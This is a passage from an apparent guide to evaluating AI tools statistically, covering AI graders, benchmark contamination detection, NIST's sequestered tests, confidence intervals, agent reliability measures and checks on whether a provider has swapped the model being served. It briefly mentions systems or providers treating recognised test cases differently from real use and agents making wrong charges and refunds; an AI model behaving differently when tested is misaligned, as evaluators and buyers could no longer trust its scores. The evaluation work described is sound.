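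Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that an uncorrected approval rate is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With the error rates in this example, it is too high when the true rate is below about 89% and too low when the true rate is above that. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If the grader had scored 1,000 letters and the clerks had labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the interval would run from about 72% to 90%. Grading more letters by machine would narrow it only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled sample.

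*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a better grader. Its researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 65,704 pairs to estimate how often different reviews of the same scientific paper contained similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all the other pairs.

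That assumption can fail when testers compare two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One grader approved Gemma's right answers only about 9 points more often than its wrong ones, while the gap for Qwen was 38 points. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by less. If the county compares two vendors, its clerks should therefore label a sample of letters from each. If the grader approves bad letters almost as often as good ones, the county needs a better grader or more human labelling, because the correction divides by the difference between those two approval rates, and a difference close to zero magnifies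 small errors.

### Contamination and the limits of detecting it

Contamination occurs when a system is exposed to test questions or answers before the test, which inflates its score. It is often unintentional. Developers train models on text gathered from the web, where people post benchmark questions, solutions and slightly altered copies. It can also happen later, when developers refine a model on exercises that include test material.

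Because few developers disclose their training data in enough detail, researchers have tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. One method puts a few other passages from the same dataset before a test passage and measures whether they help the model predict it. They usually help if the material is new to the model, but tend to be useless or even disruptive if the model has memorised the test passage. Another method measures whether a model predicts the test items better than similar items it cannot have seen.

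*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a benchmark, using 25 models. Only 201 of 335 checks gave the right result. The method that relied on unseen comparison items worked when those items closely matched the suspect ones, but differences unrelated to exposure could produce false positives. A version that generated artificial comparison items needed more text than most benchmarks contain. The method based on added passages gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

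Most of these techniques need the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, which sellers often withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the added-passages method so that it needs only the model's output. On 11 open models with known training data, the method ranked a dataset that the model had seen above one that it had not about 95% of the time. It did much worse on five commercial or recent large models. Two Claude models mostly replied as a chatbot would instead of continuing the passage, which made their results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected to look familiar scored close to material from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the models' skill, because a model that predicts almost every word correctly without help leaves few changes to measure, whether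 or not it has seen the text.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, concealed signs of contamination from an earlier stage. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), detectors are also weak on paraphrased questions, and none can certify that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

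Wrong reference answers can sometimes help detect contamination. Land found one model that agreed with suspected label errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A system is unlikely to arrive at the same mistakes independently, so this pattern is consistent with contamination, although training too narrowly for the benchmark could also explain it.

A positive result from a detector is a reason to question the developer, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a score is uncontaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable basis for trusting a benchmark score. A buyer who cannot get that information can test the system on new cases that have never been shared outside the office. The county's files are suitable if nobody gave them to the vendor during a sales demonstration.

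### Sequestered tests and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Sequestered test data are test cases that an independent party keeps from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme built on this idea. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers give NIST an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers volunteer their models, which NIST tests in order of arrival, as capacity allows.

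According to NIST's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, any model that works with the programme's software interface and meets its criteria is eligible. NIST protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. It publishes each model's name, scores and their uncertainty, along with the dataset, task and measure. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that NIST identifies the organisations that submit systems. A developer can therefore decline to take part, but cannot keep a bad result private once NIST has posted it.

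The evaluation period began in August 2026. That month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025 labeled "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, gives the score a system would get if it ignored the images.

| Test | Cases | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
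|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower, by giving each of the three states equal probability |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50, by guessing |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00, by always answering "no event" |

On two of the three tests, the example model did worse than a system that did not use the images, but on the public safety test it did far better. If NIST applied its published formula, the model must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events, because a single false alarm would have added at least 0.66 to the score. The programme can therefore run and score a model, but these results do not measure the leading models of late 2026. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Keeping test cases secret does not make them realistic, and a model that recognises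 scripted emergencies may do worse on real ones.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Researchers found the missing tax rule and the duplicate pages in RVL-CDIP because they could examine the benchmarks. If a sequestered test contained similar faults, only the organisations holding the data could notice them. NIST reduces the problem by publishing how it made and checked the labels, but for the genome test the checks were limited to earlier validation of the method, confirmation by experts and a spot check. A test's custodian could also let outside specialists review the cases in confidence, or publish old cases after replacing them.

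The county faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If its tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives each test file the first time the county uses it. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping or training on the files, and the county should hold some files back for testing later versions. A vendor whose tool fails may fairly ask to see the files the tool supposedly got wrong, since some reference answers may be mistaken. The county can share those files with personal details removed and use new ones in the next test.

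## How many cases are needed and how certain the result is

Suppose the county has 100 incomplete files with trustworthy reference answers, and the tool catches 94 of them. The county requires evidence that the tool's sensitivity is at least 90%. The observed 94% is above that level, but another 100 files might have produced 91 or 97 catches, so the county needs to know how much the score could vary by chance.

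### The range around a score

A confidence interval is a range calculated from test results. If the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. That percentage is not the probability that one particular interval contains it.

For a proportion such as sensitivity, a good general choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

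(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 94 catches in 100 files, the formula gives about 87.5% to 97.2%. The true sensitivity could still be 88%, so the test has not shown that it is at least 90%. If the tool catches 282 of 300 files, also 94%, the interval is about 90.7% to 96.2%, and the tool passes.

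Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the tool caught all 100 files, this formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's method would give 96.3% to 100%. The names of these methods can also mislead. NIST's online statistics handbook notes that its earlier versions called Wilson's method "Agresti-Coull", a name that usually refers to a similar but different method. A test report should therefore give the raw counts so that anyone can recompute the interval.

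About 10% of the county's applications are incomplete, so finding 300 incomplete files takes about 3,000 applications unless the sample is enriched. An enriched sample still needs plenty of complete files, because the county also requires a specificity of at least 95%. With 2,700 complete files, the tool would pass if it left just under 96% of them unflagged. With only 300, it would have to leave 293 unflagged, or 97.7%.

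### The chance that a good tool fails

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect something real, in this case a sensitivity above 90%. The table shows how often a tool would meet the county's sensitivity threshold if the county requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 90%.

| Tool's true sensitivity | 100 incomplete files | 300 incomplete files | 1,000 incomplete files |
|---|---|---|---|
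| 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 92% | 9% | 17% | 58% |
| 94% | 28% | 65% | over 99% |
| 97% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

A borderline tool rarely passes, whatever the size of the test. But with 100 files, a tool that truly catches 94% would also fail nearly three times in four, so its failure would be weak evidence against it. Using about 400 incomplete files would raise that tool's chance of passing above 80%, a common target for statistical power.

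The closer the tool's catch rate is to the threshold, the more files the county needs. A tool that catches 92% would need nearly 1,700 incomplete files for the same chance. To get that many, the county would need about 17,000 applications, and the office handled 10,000 last year. The county could accept that it will probably reject such a tool, or lower the threshold to 88% before the test if that would serve applicants well enough.

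### When the system makes no mistakes

The calculation is simpler if a system gets every test case right. Suppose its chance of being right on each case is p, and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting n cases right in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a faultless run to support a success rate above p, a system that was only as good as p should manage one no more than 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

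n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

rounded up to a whole number. Supporting a success rate of 95% takes 59 faultless cases, 99% takes 299, and 99.9% takes 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(p) is close to minus the error rate when errors are rare, the answer is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. An error rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 faultless cases, which is why Pieces Technologies' advertised hallucination rate would be so expensive to check. The same arithmetic makes testing a driverless car a matter of very many miles.

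Under this rule, 29 files without a miss would be enough to support a sensitivity of 90%. But a tool with a true sensitivity of 94% has just a 17% chance of getting through 29 files without a miss, so the rule suits only systems that almost never fail. It is also slightly more lenient than the county's interval, because it lets a borderline system pass up to 5% of the time. Allowing one error raises the number of cases needed to support 99% from 299 to 473. The tester has to choose the number of cases and allowed errors beforehand, because adding cases after a failure gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

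### Related cases count for less

All these formulas assume independent cases, meaning that the result on one gives no hint of the result on another. Files from the same household violate this assumption. If the tool cannot read a family's faded pay slip in one application, it will probably miss the same problem in the next. Testers can correct for such groups, or clusters, by calculating an effective number of cases:

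effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. Suppose the 300 incomplete files come from 100 households, with three files each, and ρ is 0.5. They provide as much information as 150 independent files. With n = 150 in Wilson's formula, a score of 94% has an interval of 89.0% to 96.8%, so the tool that passed before would now fail.

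*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends Wilson's formula in this way to surveys with grouped or weighted cases. The county's weighted sample, which put the tool's sensitivity at 82%, needs this extended formula. Ten of its 200 incomplete files carried nearly six times the weight of the others and account for most of the uncertainty. The estimate is therefore only about as precise as one from 60 equally weighted files, and the interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%.

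Tests of language models often include clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage, several wordings of one question, or several answers to it. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, includes a correction because treating repeated answers as independent makes the error look too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, keeping all the wordings of each question together. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.) If that finding is right, accurate confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

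### Comparing two systems

Suppose two vendors' tools, X and Y, process the same 300 incomplete files. X catches 282 and Y catches 270.

| | Y caught | Y missed |
|---|---|---|
| X caught | 267 | 15 |
| X missed | 3 | 15 |

If the tools were equally good and had each processed a different set of 300 files, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But they processed the same 300 files, so a paired comparison, which looks at the results file by file, is more informative. The tools had the same result on 282 files, so those files don't help determine which tool is better. On the other 18, X won 15 and Y won 3. If the tools were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those 18, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

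The advantage comes from the tools missing some of the same files. If X and Y had never missed the same file, the split would have been 30 to 18, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. With the overlap in the table, a test needs about 290 incomplete files to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap, compared with about 720 per tool if the tools are tested on separate samples. The county should also use the same files for both when it compares a tool with its clerks.

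Comparing five vendors with one another takes ten comparisons, and one may look convincing by luck. *evalci* therefore tests every pair, including those a user might prefer not to report, and applies a standard correction that raises the evidence required. Testers can also check whether a method finds differences that do not exist by comparing a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with two sets of answers from the same model.

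### Systems that answer differently each time

A tool built on a language model may flag a file on one run and pass it on the next. Its score then varies for two reasons: the test may contain unusually easy or hard files, and the tool may be lucky or unlucky on each. If a tester runs each of n files K times,

standard error² = B/n + W/(n × K)

where B measures how much the tool's success rate varies from file to file, and W measures how much its results vary on the same file.

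Suppose a tool is always right on 80% of files and right half the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Then B, the variance between files, is 0.04, and W, the average variance between runs on the same file, is 0.05. With 100 files run once each, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. Running each file five times lowers it to 2.2 points, but no number of repeats can bring it below 2.0. Running 500 different files once each lowers it to 1.3 points. New files therefore reduce the error more than repeats do, but repeats need no extra labelling, so they may be the better choice when labels are expensive.

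Repeats are especially useful in paired comparisons, where both systems answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined millions of answers and found that in such comparisons, the variation among a system's answers to the same question typically added more noise than the choice of questions did. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore raise statistical power considerably. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends repeated answers, but advises against changing a model's temperature (which controls how random its answers are) just to reduce the variance. A buyer needs to know how the system performs at the temperature that will be used after deployment.

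Two common measures of repeated performance have nearly identical names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task with a 90% success rate, pass@5 is above 99.9% and pass^5 is 59%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works. Pass^k is closer to what the county needs from a tool that must handle the same kind of file correctly every day.

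The chance that a system succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the chance that it succeeds every time are both hard to estimate from a few attempts. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn that pass@k can rank models unreliably when trials are few, and propose estimating the underlying success probability instead, with an interval around it. Long runs of success are even harder to predict. A system that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has a 77% chance of a perfect score in five attempts, but only about a 5% chance of 60 successes in a row. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces this problem by first estimating how success rates are distributed across all the tasks in a test. With ten trials per task, this cut the average error in predicting 60 straight successes from 12 percentage points to 5. For runs no longer than the number of trials, the simple estimate was more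 accurate on two of the three datasets.

### A benchmark's questions and the wider class

A vendor's benchmark score can be used to measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Neither measures performance on other kinds of work.

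If the county runs the imaginary 90% tool five times on each of 100 files, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point for those files alone, because only the tool's inconsistency between runs is left to chance. The standard error is 2.2 points for the whole stream of similar applications. The county needs the second figure because it already knows the answers for the test files.

The usual calculation averages the scores on all the questions and divides their standard deviation by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models may also differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider class of questions. A vendor could then truthfully say that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even though the evidence would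 not show that the model was better at that kind of question in general.

Keller and colleagues also apply generalized linear mixed models, a method well established in other fields. In a simple version,

ln(chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong one) = system's ability − question's difficulty

The mixed model estimates an ability for each system and treats the question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random quantities. It was applied to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA's science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals around them were narrower. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check.

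The method can also reveal differences between tasks with the same average score. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same table question than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between table questions. A tester would therefore look for the kinds of table question that cause errors, and would want more repeated runs on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for models, so a buyer should not assume that a case people find easy will be easy for a model.

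### Mouzouni's reliability level

Mouzouni proposes a single number, the reliability level, for how far to trust a black-box system on a given task. A tester asks the system each question several times (ten in the main experiments), groups answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by frequency. The tester then counts how often the most frequent answer is acceptable on a calibration set of labelled cases, and divides that count by the number of cases plus one. GPT-4.1's reliability level on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was 69.9%, which corresponds to 58 acceptable answers on 82 problems (58 ÷ 83).

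The table gives the levels for academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), each based on 500 calibration cases. The figures in brackets are lower bounds at 95% confidence.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% (80.6%) | 94.6% (92.9%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.6% (78.7%) | 96.0% (94.5%) |
| Mistral Small | 77.8% (74.7%) | 93.8% (91.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7% (63.2%) | 95.4% (93.8%) |
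| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% (63.0%) | 89.8% (87.5%) |

A buyer with a minimum requirement should use the lower bound, because the level is an estimate that overstates the true rate nearly half the time. With just 82 cases, GPT-4.1's lower bound on HumanEval was 61.4%, more than eight points below its level.

The level describes a system that answers ten times and uses the most frequent answer. A buyer who plans to ask once should expect single-answer accuracy, although the difference may be small. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, accuracy was 78.8% with one answer and 79.8% with the most frequent of ten. Repetition helps when errors are spread across different wrong answers, but if the system's most likely answer is wrong, repetition makes the mistake look more certain.

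The ranking also supports a guarantee for new cases. The tester records how far down the list the first acceptable answer lies in each calibration case and sets a cut-off that covers, say, 90% of them. For a new case, the system gives every answer above the cut-off, plus a flag if the right answer may lie outside the list. At least 90% of the time, the list will contain an acceptable answer or carry the flag. But on three of the five benchmarks, the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of GPT-4.1's cases, including many that it answered correctly, so the flag was of little use for judging any particular answer.

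Both the level and the guarantee assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics. Hand-picking hard cases for calibration violates this assumption, as does updating the system afterward. Levels measured on public benchmarks do not transfer to a county office, and the benchmarks may also have been in the training data. Mouzouni recommends calibrating on a few hundred labelled cases from the buyer's own field. Running the system is cheap compared with labelling those cases. Ten answers per case on all five benchmarks cost at most $84 with GPT-4.1.

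### Measuring the reliability of agents

An AI agent can look up records, send messages and issue refunds, so an unlucky run may do more harm than a wrong answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a single successful run may also reflect luck. The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve measures in four groups.

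| Group | What it measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | Outcomes remained inconsistent in all models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and format changes, but many were sensitive to rewording |
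| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved in recent models; the separation improved on only one of two benchmarks |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent leading models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

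Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, one with four scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while an agent that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04. However, five runs tend to overstate consistency. If every outcome were a coin toss, the score should be 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because five tosses never split evenly and occasionally all agree.

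Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, all of which predate the leading models of late 2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, and outcomes varied even though they set temperature to zero where possible. Server load and tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer even at temperature zero.

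Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, rose only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

These trends come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. The customer-service results are especially uncertain because 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors, which left only 26. An agent that completed 21 of those would have an accuracy of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 91%. Another source of uncertainty is that an AI model judged the safety violations.

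Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate measures because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two equally accurate agents can pose quite different problems. They accept that a perfect agent would not need these measures, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. If the county's tool always misses pay slips in one format, the office can send those files to a clerk, but if its misses change from run to run, a clerk has to check every file.

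## Running the test so that others can repeat and trust it

Two testers could give the county's tool the same 3,000 applications and report different scores. One might use version 3.2 and the other version 3.3, or one might count a file that crashed the tool as a miss while the other leaves it out. A test protocol is a written procedure that settles these choices by fixing the cases, settings, scoring and analysis before anyone sees a result.

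Two public guides cover most of what a protocol for a language model needs. One of them, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or independently test AI. NIST released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but had not listed a final version among its AI centre's announcements by early December.

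The second guide is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It grew out of a meeting with companies in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the agreement reached there preliminary. Both guides are voluntary.

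### Writing the protocol

A protocol starts by identifying the exact system under test. For the county, this means recording the versions of both the vendor's tool and the language model inside it, which may come from another company and change on that company's schedule. The county should also record who runs the model. The Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Some store its parameters less precisely to save money (quantisation), and some limit how much text it can take in at once.

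Next, the county should copy the test settings from its planned use. These are the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, its temperature, how much it reasons before answering, whether its safeguards are on, and how many times it attempts each case. If the office will feed in ordinary scans and run the tool once per file, a vendor's engineer shouldn't straighten the scans beforehand or keep the best of three runs.

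The protocol also needs a rule for runs that produce no answer. Suppose the tool crashes on 12 of the county's 300 incomplete files and catches 276 of the other 288. If the county leaves out the crashes, sensitivity is 95.8%, with a 95% interval that starts at 92.9%, and the tool passes. If it counts them as misses, sensitivity is 92%, the interval starts at 88.4%, and the tool fails. Counting them as misses is usually right, because an applicant whose file crashed the tool is no better off than one whose file the tool misread. But if the tester's own equipment caused the crash, such as through a broken internet connection, the county can rerun every file the fault affected, including any that the tool did answer.

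The Network regards preregistration as best practice. Testers describe the planned experiments and draft the report, have others review and approve both, and only then gain access to the model. An empty results table in the draft shows which comparisons the testers planned, so readers can ask why if the final report contains a different one.

### Tuning, piloting and debugging

Testers often have to adjust a system before they can test it fairly, because it may misunderstand an instruction or give its answer in a format that the scoring software can't read. Researchers call these adjustments "capability elicitation". The danger is that testers keep adjusting until the score on the test cases looks good.

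Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 100 cases and reports the best score. If each prompt has a true accuracy of 90% and luck affects each one independently, the best score will be about 94% on average, four points too high. The inflation is smaller when all ten prompts fail on the same hard cases, but it rarely disappears.

The Network says that tuning and reporting results on the same data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It therefore recommends splitting the cases into three sets with no overlap. Testers use two to five cases to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% of the cases for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

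Those percentages would be a poor choice for the county. If it kept only 75 of its 300 incomplete files for the final test, the tool would have to catch at least 73 of them to pass. A tool with a true sensitivity of 94% would pass only about 16% of the time, compared with 65% if the county used all 300. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. The county could tune on 50 older files, whose reference answers need less checking, and keep all 300 for the final test.

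Before the full run, testers try the whole procedure on a few cases to see whether the software records everything and scores answers correctly. The Network also suggests using these cases to check that results roughly match published ones, in case the provider is serving the model in a degraded state. Five cases are too few for this, because a model whose accuracy had dropped from 90% to 70% would still get at least four right more than half the time. The check needs at least dozens of cases.

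Debugging during the run can bias the result. If a tool has a 90% chance of being right on each file, and testers rerun only the files it got wrong, its score will rise to about 99% without any improvement in the tool. When testers find a bug, they should fix it and rerun every case it could have affected, including those the tool got right. The report should give the number of reruns and the reason for each.

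The Network advises keeping the complete logs, including the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and the verdicts of any AI grader. Each log needs to be labelled as debugging, tuning or the final run. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the reported run was the first or the best of several.

### Identical settings or each system's best

Testers comparing systems should score all the systems' answers the same way. Whether the systems should also run under the same settings depends on the purpose of the test. The Network points out that testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better prompt.

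The choice of set-up can change a score substantially, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The fewer actions it needs compared with people, the higher its score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

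The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports full results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
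|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usual headline comparison was 62.7% against 99.9%, the best score on each set-up, but those scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the gap between the set-ups was 80 points. Effort greatly affected scores on the standard set-up and had very little effect on the adapted one, so a tester studying the effect of effort would reach opposite conclusions on the two. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 on the adapted set-up, compared with $26,000 on the standard one.

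OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers read the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

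OpenAI argues that its customers use these settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because ARC Prize wants to know how models compare when each has to decide for itself what to remember, while a company that plans to buy OpenAI's service wants to know how that service performs. A shared interface may also suit some models better than others, and The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results both with and without provider-specific settings.

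It is a serious mistake to compare one system's best set-up with another's standard one. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than the official 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with Strands Agents' own software. Strands Agents was promoting that software and OpenAI was promoting its interface, so each had a reason to look for settings that raised the score. Readers also need to check that two scores come from the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's often-quoted 7.8% does not come from the public games used for the 38.3%, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of the new settings.

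Government testers have had the same problem. In the Network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, hallucinations and several languages. The US Department of Commerce reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

The county could give both vendors the same 50 tuning files, the same two weeks and the same limit on cost per application. Each vendor would choose its own settings and submit them in writing, and the county would run both tools on files that neither vendor had seen. This compares the products as the county could buy them, and neither vendor can blame a low score on a prompt that suited its competitor.

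### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A test result applies only to the version tested, and a buyer who reaches a model over the internet can't see which version they are using. A product name may refer to whatever version is newest. The provider can also change the hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the model, or send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. Many such changes are improvements, but a version that is better on average may be worse at the buyer's task, such as reading pay slips.

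The county can run the same test again on files it held back, but this check has limited statistical power. In the earlier example, detecting a four-point difference between two vendors' tools took about 290 incomplete files, and comparing March's version with June's needs a similar number. Two versions can also get the same score while making different mistakes.

A more sensitive check compares the answers themselves. The tester sends each prompt to the service several times in March and again in June, then calculates how similar the answers are within each month and between the two months. If the service hasn't changed, answers from different months should be about as similar as answers from the same month. To allow for chance, the tester shuffles the labels "March" and "June" thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If that happens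 in fewer than 1% of shuffles, the service has probably changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test of this kind on commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes those models' parameters, the researchers could run genuine copies for comparison. Answers from 11 of the 31 services had a different distribution from the genuine model's. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against the kinds of alteration tested, so it would miss a typical one nearly a quarter of the time.

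When a model's parameters are secret, the tester has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that something has changed since the first test, but it cannot show that the service was running the advertised model at that time. A change in the answers also doesn't prove that performance has declined, because new chips or a corrected spelling in the hidden instructions could change them too.

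Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If a provider sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average difference between the old and new answers shrinks to a tenth of what full substitution would produce, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. A provider that recognised the test prompts could answer all of them with the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only methods were weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to each word were stronger, but many services do not reveal those probabilities.

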